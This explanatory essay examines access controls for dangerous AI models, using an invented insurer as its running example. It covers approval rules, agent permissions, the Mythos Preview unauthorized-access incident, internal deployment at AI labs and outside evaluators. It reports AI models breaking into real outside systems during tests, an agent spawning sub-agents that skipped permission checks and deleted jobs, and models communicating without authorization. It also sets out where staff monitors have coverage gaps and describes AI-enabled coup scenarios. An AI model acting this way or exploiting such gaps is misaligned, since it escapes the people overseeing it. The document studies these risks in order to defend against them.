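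Requiring a second person to approve every prompt is the worst choice. It would take 63 reviewers, they would soon stop reading the prompts, and even a careful reviewer would struggle to judge a prompt without the rest of the conversation. Safety classifiers are better suited to this work.

Approving projects takes little effort and gives the approver something she can judge, such as whether the insurer plans to test its payment server this week. But the programmer can get approval for one test and then run another. The insurer can reduce this risk by having someone compare a sample of the logs with the approved plans.

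Approving outputs, as OpenSAFELY does, lets the approver judge the result instead of relying on the requester's promise, but it requires mediated access. A two-person rule is most practical for actions that are rare and easy to recognize, such as releasing a finished exploit or copying a model's weights.

### One approval, thousands of actions

AI agents make prior approval less informative. An agent is a model that works toward a goal by taking many steps on its own, such as reading files, running programs and trying again when something fails.

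Suppose a programmer gets approval to have an agent test the payment server overnight, and by morning the agent has taken 2,000 actions. At step 1,400 it finds a password for a supplier's computer, and in the next step it uses it to log in. The approver agreed to a test of one server and never thought about the supplier. The FBI's batch searches had a similar problem.

Approving each action wouldn't work either. At 20 seconds each, 2,000 approvals would take about 11 hours, and the agent would spend most of the night waiting. Long before the end, the approver would probably be clicking "yes" without looking, which is the 90% case in the arithmetic.

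Approving limits that software enforces makes more sense than approving each action. The approval could name the servers the agent may contact, the accounts it may use and when its access ends. The agent would need fresh approval for a few serious steps, such as attacking a system that isn't on the list. If that happened three times a night, somebody could think properly about each request. The approver would still have to set sensible limits, because a list that includes "all internal systems" would restrict the agent very little.

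### What the approver has to know

To judge a request, the approver needs to know who owns the target, whether the owner has agreed to the test, and what the model will be able to reach. She also needs to know what the result will contain, who will get it, and what the requester has asked for before.

She should get as much of this as possible from sources other than the request. If the form lists the payment team as the server's owner and she relies on that, she is doing a primed check, as the second nurse does when she has just heard the answer. She should look up the owner in the company's own records instead.

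Some of these questions are technical. An approver who can't read attack code can confirm that a test is scheduled, but she can't tell whether the code also copies customer records. At the insurer, perhaps only the eight attackers can read it well, and they are close colleagues, so the most competent approvers are also the least independent. One solution is to have another attacker read the code and the manager responsible for the payment server confirm that she wants the test. A corrupt attacker would then have to win over someone outside his team.

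### Making the second person useful

An approver's independence depends partly on who picks them. The insurer's software could assign approvers at random, so that a requester can't choose a friend or whoever reads requests least carefully. Random assignment also breaks up the long partnerships that helped Schikora's officials and bribers cooperate. But it keeps any single approver from getting to know a programmer's habits, so each one should see the programmer's past requests.

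Approvers also need time. Reviewing forty project requests a day at ten minutes each takes nearly seven hours, which is a full-time job. If the insurer gives this work to someone who already has a full-time job, it will probably get the kind of approval that removes a tenth of the risk.

Approvers also need to be able to refuse in practice. Many of the officials in Schikora's study gave up their formal veto after a short chat. A junior analyst will find it even harder to refuse the head of security. The insurer could let approvers refuse without having to persuade the requester, and could send disputed requests to a third person. The head of security's requests should go to an approver who doesn't report to him.

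The insurer can test whether its approval process works by planting fake bad requests among the real ones. If approvers let through 2 of 20, its best estimate is that they miss 10%, though with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If they let through 18 of 20, the insurer can conclude without more testing that it needs to replace the approvers or give them far fewer requests to read.

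## How privileged-access management works and how it fails

Privileged-access management includes a second person's approval, but it also sets how long a permission lasts, what the company records and who reads the record. With these controls, the insurer could let many people ask to use the restricted model while only a few can use it at any one time. This is a middle option between a unit of eight and open access for 600 programmers.

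### One request from start to finish

Suppose the insurer has Anthropic's Defense Access, and the programmer who wrote the payment code thinks she has found a flaw in it. On Tuesday at ten she asks for three hours with the restricted model to confirm that an attacker could exploit it.

She first proves who she is with a phishing-resistant login on a laptop that the insurer manages, so a thief who has her password but not her laptop can't get in. *Design for Least Privilege*, a guide by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, recommends basing access on what the company knows about the person and the device. Being on the office network should not count toward access.

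Next the programmer states her purpose by entering the number of a bug report. Google's engineers call this *structured justification*, and its advantage is that software can check it. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, the software can confirm that the case he cited is about that customer. The FBI's drop-down menu was too easy to click through, and software can't easily check what people type into a blank box. A bug report avoids both problems, though she could have written a false report herself.

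A colleague then approves the request. This step corresponds to a rule called dual authorization in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue usually known as SP 800-53 that many American organizations follow. *AC-3 Access Enforcement*, which reproduces the rule, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. But each organization decides which actions need two people, so the insurer could follow the rule while requiring a second person for almost no actions.

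Before ten she was only eligible for access. After the approval, software adds her to the workspace that has the Defense Access grant, and at one o'clock it removes her. This applies least privilege to time as well as to tasks. Anthropic's setup steps have an administrator add people to a workspace but don't include an end date, so the insurer would need its own software to remove people on time, or an administrator would have to remember to do it.

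While she works, Anthropic and the insurer record her prompts and the model's answers. Any credentials her programs use should expire when her permission does. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity and gets a temporary credential, so there is no permanent key to steal.

Every few months, somebody reviews the list of eligible people and checks whether each person still does the work that requires access, such as working on the payment code. SP 800-53 also requires such reviews, but in the older wording that Tenable's *NIST 800-53* reproduces, the organization chooses how often to do them.

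The last control is an emergency override, like the one in hospitals. Barrett and colleagues would limit it to the few people responsible for keeping a service running, monitor every use, and test it regularly to make sure it works when needed. Google is stricter with its most critical services, where even emergency access needs another person's approval, except when Google has locked itself out and needs to get back in. The insurer could keep two people on call so that one can approve the other's emergency access.

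Separation of duties applies to the whole sequence. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the people who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit. Otherwise, administrators could grant themselves access to the model and then delete the record of it.

### Accounts for AI agents

STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* applies the least-privilege rule to users and "processes acting on behalf of users". An AI agent is such a process. If the programmer lets an agent work through her account, it can reach everything she can, including her email, and the log may not show which of them did what. The agent should have its own account, with access only to a practice copy of the payment server.

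NIST's *AC-6 Least Privilege* also suggests separate *processing domains*, such as a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. An agent can have wide powers inside the virtual machine and very few outside it.

Four incidents in 2026 show why software or hardware has to enforce such limits. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models were running without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

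Separation protected Anthropic, which ran the tests on dedicated infrastructure that couldn't reach its sensitive internal systems. The only thing keeping the models away from the outside organizations was a sentence in the instructions that turned out to be false.

### What each control can stop

| Control | Misuse it can stop | Misuse it misses or only records |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and device check | A thief who has only a password | Anything the real employee does |
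| Purpose checked against a record | Requests with no real task behind them | A second purpose hidden behind a real task |
| Another person's approval | Requests that a careful approver recognizes as wrong | Whatever happens after approval |
| Time limit and automatic expiry | Use of a forgotten permission | Misuse during the permitted hours |
| Recorded session | None directly, though it may deter people | Everything the log covers |
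| Periodic review | Later misuse by people who no longer need access | Misuse before the review |
| Emergency override | None, because it goes around the other controls | Misuse by whoever invokes it |

Time limits work particularly well against stolen accounts. Suppose each of the 600 programmers needs the restricted model for three hours a month, always during office hours. That is 1,800 hours of use spread over about 168 working hours, so on average about 11 people have access at once, which is close to the size of the insurer's eight-person unit. Someone who steals a programmer's login would usually find that it has no active access, and would have to request it, give a reason and get approval.

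A dishonest programmer loses much less. All 600 programmers get a turn over the course of a month, so he can wait for his. If he has a genuine bug report, he can spend two hours on it and use the third hour to look for a flaw to keep for himself. The log will contain his prompts, but to catch him, somebody has to read them and understand what he was doing.

### Google's engineers and live systems

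Google has described how it removed most of its engineers' permanent access to its *production* systems, the computers that run its live services. The engineers used to log in through SSH, a tool that opens a command line on a remote machine, where they could type almost any command.

*How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) describes how the company first monitored staff access to production machines by logging SSH use centrally and having software search the commands for malicious behaviour. But this detects malicious commands only after they have run, and people can disguise what they type. Google therefore also stopped most staff from opening a command line on these machines at all.

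The replacement depended on the job. Teams with predictable tasks got tools that each do only a few things. Others got *safe proxies*, programs that run commands on an engineer's behalf. A safe proxy may immediately carry out a harmless command, such as listing how much computing power a service is using, but it requires another person's approval for a risky one, such as deleting data. A few teams that work on the lowest layers of the system kept the command line but need approval to use it. Engineers who need wider powers for a particular job can request temporary membership of a privileged role, typically for less than a day.

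Google reports that these temporary grants are "exceedingly rare" for its most sensitive roles, and so rare for its most critical services that a security team checks every one. This is fairly good evidence that a huge company can operate with very little permanent access. It doesn't show how much misuse the change prevented, because Google doesn't compare misuse before and after. The evidence also comes only from Google, which sells cloud computing and tells its customers about similar limits on staff access to their data.

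The case is stronger for accidents, because it is easy to see how the tools prevent them. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), by two Google engineers, describes someone who wants to shut down a service on an unused group of machines but mistypes the name and shuts down a live group instead. Software can check whether the group is live before it runs the command, without judging whether the engineer is honest.

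Their next scenario is an engineer who wants to cause an outage and picks the live group on purpose. There are sometimes good reasons to shut down a live service, so he can invent one, and somebody has to recognize that it's false. The tools still limit him to the commands they offer, but they can't distinguish a bad reason from a good one. Beekley, another Google engineer, names mistakes and compromised accounts as the risks of production access, and the controls seem best suited to those two risks.

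Both sides of the AI dispute can cite Google's experience. Supporters of a gatekeeping unit can point out that Google had excellent monitoring and decided it wasn't enough. But Google responded mostly by giving people narrower tools, and it didn't hand all the work to a small team. Barrett and colleagues advise against open-ended interfaces because it is hard to limit or audit what people do in them, and a chat window with a restricted model is about as open-ended as an interface can be. So the evidence supports a tool like the Claude Security scanner at least as much as it supports a unit.

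Few companies could copy Google quickly. *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*, a talk for security practitioners, observes that engineers commonly work in production systems every day, even at companies with strong security programmes. The insurer has less to change if it starts with one AI model that nobody depends on yet.

### The Mythos Preview incident

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model and Project Glasswing, a scheme for selected organizations to use the model for defence. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) counts 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organizations. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since April 7.

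Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. It didn't confirm who got in, when, how, or what they did.

Those details come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which cites documents and one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but weaker evidence of how it got in or what else it had done. Other outlets' coverage adds little confirmation because most of it repeated Bloomberg's.

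According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026), the group was reportedly "building simple websites". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group avoided offensive tasks to evade detection. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic doesn't seem to have confirmed. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

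The accounts differ on the contractor's role. SiliconANGLE reports that the group used the credentials of one of its own members, who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, together with information from a data breach at another company. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026) calls the credentials "compromised", which would suggest theft. The difference would matter to the insurer because a better login can stop a thief but does much less against a contractor who shares access with friends.

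Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what its investigation found, so any conclusion about which controls failed is an inference that depends on Bloomberg's account being roughly right. Anthropic later published a good deal about separate incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests.

Working out where a model is shouldn't be enough to use it. The system may have accepted the contractor's login for a model he had no permission to use, which would be a failure of least privilege. Or he may have had permission to use Mythos, and other people used his access. In that case the identity check was too weak, because a login tied to his own managed device would have made sharing harder.

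The access also lasted about two weeks. If his permission had expired after a day, the group would have had to request access again with a new reason. The public reports give no sign that Anthropic or the contractor noticed before Bloomberg asked, though they may have noticed and kept quiet.

If nobody noticed, it may be partly because the requests were harmless. Software that searches prompts for attacks would find nothing wrong with a request for a simple website. Software might have worked better if it compared prompts with the person's job, since someone who evaluates models has little obvious reason to keep building websites with an unreleased one.

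Security firms quickly drew lessons from the incident. PointGuard AI followed its account with a promotion for its own product. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the controlled release had "failed at its weakest link". IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that the firm's security advisers want companies to scrutinize AI suppliers more closely. The advice is sensible, but it comes from people who sell security products or advice, and none of it is evidence that a particular product would have kept the group out.

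### Contractors and shared accounts

Contractors' access is hard to manage because the insurer knows which systems an outside tester can reach, but her own firm is the one that knows when she resigns. If she leaves and nobody tells the insurer, her account stays open. The insurer can limit the damage by making her request access again every week.

The insurer can also give contractors named accounts and insurer-owned laptops, so that its usual controls apply to them. This doesn't help when contractors work on their own systems. The Mythos access reportedly came through a supplier's environment, and the four test incidents happened in tests that a single outside partner had built. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the test incidents as partly "a failure of operational security". A company that sends dangerous work to a supplier depends on that supplier's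 settings and should probably check them itself before work starts.

If the insurer's eight attackers all share one login, the log can show that the account wrote an exploit at midnight but not who was typing. Anyone who leaves the team also still knows the password, so the older NIST wording requires a procedure for reissuing shared credentials when someone leaves the group. The insurer would do better to give each attacker a separate account, which costs very little for eight people.

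### Permissions that outlive the need

Companies often give people more access than they need and then forget about it. *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, a set of notes from the marketing software company Emarsys, describes a time when every developer and operator there permanently held the powerful "Owner" role on all the company's Google Cloud projects. Even mobile engineers and software testers who didn't run the live systems had it. Emarsys recognized that this was a risk if anyone's account was compromised, and the notes describe replacing the permanent roles with temporary grants.

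Periodic reviews are supposed to catch this, but reviewers have an incentive to leave doubtful names on the list. A person who loses access he needs will complain within the hour, while leaving access with someone who doesn't need it may cause no visible problem for years.

Automatic expiry works better because access ends if nobody does anything, and the person who needs it has to ask for it. The FBI's new search default worked in a similar way.

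### Administrators who can let themselves in

Requiring a second administrator to approve changes to the access list would make it harder for an administrator to add himself, but companies may have to turn this requirement on. Devicebase (2025) reproduces Google's notice about such a feature for its Workspace office software. Google left it off by default and offered it only to customers with at least two top-level administrators. A firm with only one administrator would have nobody to give the second approval.

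The approval rule is also just a setting, so an administrator who can turn it off by himself can add his name to the access list and then turn the rule back on. The insurer could have its system alert an internal auditor whenever anyone changes the rule or the list, and keep those alerts where the administrators can't delete them. The alerts wouldn't stop the change, but the auditor could remove the access within minutes if she is at her desk.

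### Logs that nobody reads

The earliest of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems happened in January 2026. Anthropic had the transcript but didn't find the incident until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. Staff found that set while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. No human team could read that many transcripts, so AI may be making this old weakness easier to fix. But the January transcript went unread for about seven months because nobody had searched for it.

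Even when someone notices a problem, they may not pass the information on. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar cites an OpenAI report about unauthorized communication by the company's models. An internal team had observed this communication as early as late May, but its significance "was not escalated".

Who reads the records also matters. Barrett and colleagues explain that a teammate knows what normal work looks like and can notice when a coworker keeps opening something he doesn't need. A central team is better at connecting odd events across departments, such as when an intruder moves from one team's systems to another's. Google uses teammates to review emergency overrides and a central team to look for break-ins. At the insurer, a colleague on the payment team could skim the record of the programmer's three hours in a few minutes and would probably notice a question about the claims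 database. But teammates may also be friends, and the guide warns that audits can become rubber stamps if nobody at the company values them.

Some companies don't want an AI developer to keep their prompts. For these companies, Anthropic is building Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). Once it is generally available, eligible organizations will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control. This protects customers' secrets, but it could also give a customer's own administrators access to the record of misuse. If the insurer chose this option, it would need to make sure that people who can use the restricted model can't edit the log.

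## Who can use the most dangerous models inside AI companies

AI developers use their own models, often before customers can and sometimes with fewer safeguards. A developer decides which of its staff may prompt a dangerous model, and no other company has to approve that access or can revoke it. Its internal rules therefore matter at least as much as its rules for customers, but outsiders know much less about the internal rules.

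Three kinds of access matter. An employee with access to a model's weights could copy the model and run it elsewhere without safeguards. An employee with access to an unreleased model can use a more capable model than any customer has, but only through the company's systems. An employee with access to a version that lacks safety training, often called a *helpful-only* model, can ask for things that the ordinary version refuses. Safety researchers need these versions to find out what a model could do for a criminal, but they don't need a copy of the weights.

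### Two signatures for the weights

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten notable controls for protecting model weights. One is a two-person rule, which requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights. Plans from 2024, which are still on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), describe the intended steps. The employee would confirm the request on a hardware device and give a reason, a colleague would approve it, and the access would be temporary.

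Other controls on the list would slow down a thief who got that far. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Suppose the weights take up 5 terabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes a second. Copying them out would take nearly six days, which gives the security team time to notice. (Both numbers are invented, though Anthropic does describe its weights as multi-terabyte.)

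It is hard to judge how strict the two-person rule is in practice, and it might have large exceptions or none. A commentary on the company's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and didn't say which six.

Anthropic also doesn't promise that these controls will stop its most privileged staff. Until May 2025, its policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that its current security standard, ASL-3, is meant to stop. That month, it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. In the February report, "sophisticated" refers to access rather than skill, and covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access.

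The exclusion was still in place in August 2026. According to the commentary, Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently defend against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state hackers. Anthropic does apply the two-person rule to such insiders, but it won't guarantee that the rule will stop them.

The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the change. Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people getting a model that would help them make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that bypasses the safeguards than through theft, and that the few employees capable of theft didn't change the risk much. That is reasonable if the risk grows with the number of users, but less convincing if one expert with an unguarded model could do enormous harm, as the anthrax letters suggest.

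The same policy gives the AI industry much stricter advice. Once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. The policy says this will probably require internal compartments, controls or monitoring that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But Anthropic says it can't commit to following this advice on its own, because a developer that paused to do so might fall behind less careful ones.

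### RAND's security levels

The research institute RAND published a common scale for such promises in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the attackers whom a developer could probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional criminals who attack whatever looks easy.
- Level 3 stops organized cybercrime groups and insiders.
- Level 4 stops routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
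- Level 5 stops the operations that the most capable of those agencies treat as a top priority.

RAND's level 3 covers threats from insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes insiders who can access the weights. RAND also recommends authorizing fewer people to access weights. The simplest argument for such a gate is that few employees need a copy of the model, so the company loses little by refusing the rest.

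Anthropic advises the industry to adopt security at roughly level 4 on RAND's scale for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that dramatically speed up AI research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended about level 2 on the same scale for models that give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations don't show what level either company has reached.

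### Unreleased models

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2. The company said it had no current plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A drawback of keeping a model inside the company is that staff may be using the most capable model before anyone has tested it as thoroughly as the ones on sale.

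*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than two dozen sources described debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing their strongest models and use them only internally. Many employees reportedly doubt that anyone can release these models safely. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This seems right, since staff could still misuse a model that the public can't access.

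Someone then has to decide which staff can use the model. Stix and colleagues, at the research organization Apollo Research, say access may go to the whole company, selected teams, or a few leaders. If everyone at an invented developer with 4,000 employees can prompt the model, any of them might misuse it, but many people also know what it can do. Limiting access to a biology team and a security team resembles the insurer's gatekeeping unit. If only the chief executive and four deputies have access, there are very few accounts to steal, but almost nobody would notice what the five do with the model.

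Apollo's proposal is closest to the middle option. A written policy would set out who may use an internal model and for what, in tiers based on need and perhaps on security clearance. Before using a model internally, the developer would test it for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and write a system card describing its abilities and safeguards. Cleared staff and relevant government agencies would see the important findings. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the policy through technical monitoring and human review.

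The design is sensible, and two bodies are better than one that checks itself. But both would be part of the company, and board members who owe their jobs to the chief executive may not restrain him much.

The developers' published rules say more about when to review a model than about who may use it:

- Anthropic promises a public risk analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This covers only the risks from automated AI research and from models that act against their developers' wishes, and the analysis can come after staff have started using the model.
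- OpenAI's framework, in its April 2025 version, covered important AI agents that only its own staff use. It also required safeguards during development, and not just before release, for any model rated "Critical".
- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework called for a safety review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

None of these rules sets a number of users or restricts an unreleased model to a named team, although Anthropic imposes both limits on customers with Red Team Access. Developers may have equally strict internal rules that they keep private. In 2025, Stix and colleagues described a "significant information gap" about how companies organize internal use, and much is still unknown.

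### Models without the usual safeguards

In Anthropic's worst known lapse in this area, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside workers rate and test Claude's answers. A setting meant to exempt only Anthropic's own staff had turned them off. It had also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer.

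According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access, and they exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. Outside suppliers had vetted these people. Anthropic concedes that many of the suppliers' checks wouldn't have stopped even the less skilled of the two kinds of weapon-maker it plans for, so someone trying to make a weapon could probably have been hired.

Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations and mark those that were high risk. It marked 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about what happened, though the search could have missed misuse by someone careful, and Anthropic now thinks it is more likely to have other gaps of this kind. The February report had overlooked these platforms entirely. Without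 anyone deciding that it should, an exemption that made sense for a few hundred trusted researchers had come to cover 50,000 people Anthropic didn't know.

The August report also describes an incident that closely matches the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview that Bloomberg reported in April. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in one of these platforms to get an API key. The key worked for several weeks and gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. If this is the same incident, Anthropic has now given a fuller explanation, which points to a software flaw more than a borrowed login. A shorter-lived key would have helped, as would one limited to the models the contractors were supposed to rate.

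Government users get a different exemption. Anthropic's February report mentions Claude Gov, a version that refuses fewer national security requests. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work on approved networks. Anthropic didn't monitor their use, so it relied entirely on these requirements and on any checks the agencies ran themselves.

### How Anthropic monitors its own staff

Anthropic checks its employees' use of Claude with other Claude models. The February report describes a supervisor model that reviewed at least 10% of the code changes and commands Claude produced for more than 90% of employees. The supervisor raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Software filtered out common false alarms and summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In tests, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks and nearly all the attacks in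 some smaller sets.

By July, coverage depended heavily on how an employee used the model. The table shows the rates from the August report, as given in the commentary. The last column is the chance that the monitor would look at at least one of ten harmful actions if it sampled them independently.

| Type of internal use | Share the monitor checks | Chance that it sees at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
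| Reasoning by common AI agents | All | 100% |
| Other reasoning where the model uses tools | 5% | 40% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% |
| Other use through the API with tools | 0.2% | 2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.2% |

These monitors might also review a harmful action without flagging it. They look mainly for models that misbehave, so they could miss an employee who causes harm with a model that does exactly what he asks. Anthropic has separate security monitoring for malicious staff, and it screens much but not all of its internal traffic for misuse such as weapons work.

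In a case the commentary describes, an employee whose use wasn't logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed that jobs were missing but didn't notice the agents. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. An employee misusing the cluster on purpose could have left just as little trace.

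At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its best models, so the lowest rates in the table are probably out of date. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Publishing its failures may make Anthropic look worse than it deserves, because comparable figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to be public.

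### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, the US government briefly limited whom Anthropic could allow to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's export controls on the models applied to all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. The controls depended on nationality regardless of job, so a Canadian engineer who had helped to build Mythos 5 would have lost the right to prompt it.

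Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, but its staff should have been easier to sort by nationality than customers, since employers keep records of who may work for them. It is unclear how many employees lost access, or for how long. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

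Nationality was a crude test because US officials were worried that people could get around the models' safeguards, and Americans can do that as easily as anyone else. A rule based on citizenship also shuts out some of the people best able to fix the safeguards. Such a rule may make more sense against foreign governments that pressure their citizens abroad, though those governments can also recruit Americans, as the cases of Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes show.

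Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. An insurer with foreign programmers might want to know which of them a similar order would affect, and what work would stop. It would have to use this information carefully, because denying access by nationality when no order requires it could be illegal discrimination.

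### When the gatekeepers are the danger

At a leading AI company, the people a gate lets in might be more dangerous than the people it keeps out. Most of the arguments for a gate rely on the opposite assumption. A programmer at the insurer could rob it or attack another company, but a few people with exclusive use of the most capable model in the world might be able to do something much worse, and the gate would help them hide it.

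In Apollo's version of this, a developer uses its best model to do AI research. The research produces a better model, which speeds up the next round. The developer pulls further ahead and has less and less reason to sell its best models, since selling them would help its rivals catch up. The public sees only the products, so neither voters nor regulators know how far ahead the company is. Stix and colleagues fear that the company's leaders could end up with enough undetected power to disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or all at once.

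*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. If AI can do their work, a leader no longer needs their consent. The paper describes three ways this could happen. An organization could replace its staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to its head. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that others then rely on. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI capabilities that help with a coup, such as cyberattack, weapons design and strategic planning.

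A strict internal gate gives a small group exclusive access to the most dangerous models. It also makes a hidden loyalty in a model harder to find, because fewer people can examine the model.

A serious abuse is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each of them has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99.9% when 100 people know, and about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) when five know. The true figure for five is probably lower, because a leader who plans an abuse will choose people who won't talk. The earlier calculation of misuse at the insurer included the risk that each extra user would misuse the model, but not the chance that they would report someone else's misuse.

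These are scenarios, and neither work documents a case in which an AI company's leaders did anything like this. A coup would also require control of weapons, money or communications as well as a clever model, and many people outside the company would try to stop it. But AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most human work, so it would be strange for their internal rules to assume that the companies will fail.

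Opening the model to all 4,000 employees in order to watch five people would give thousands the means to do serious harm. The developer can instead separate permission to use the model from permission to see how others use it. For example, ten people could prompt it while 200 could read the logs. Davidson and his co-authors similarly want several independent groups to share dangerous capabilities, so that no single group has them alone. Separating these permissions works only if the people who watch can find out what is happening and do something about it.

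### Outside reviewers

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. Six METR staff got company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR and that METR takes no donations from AI companies. When that report appeared, OpenAI had not announced a plan to bring in outside evaluators.

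METR has shown some independence. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what the February report said about automated AI research, and promised a further review if Anthropic's updated version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions.

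METR's readers still have to take a lot on trust. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR was free to give its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but a company would also say this if the evidence were embarrassing.

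SE Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before the October arrangement, but the point about authority still applies, because if the five leaders in the earlier example were planning something, they could end the arrangement first.

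Suddenly ending METR's access would at least be public, and it would alarm employees, investors and governments, much as a bank would alarm its depositors by dismissing its auditors. So the arrangement may be better at alerting people to a problem than at preventing one. It works less well against a project kept secret from METR, because six people can't follow everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents do.

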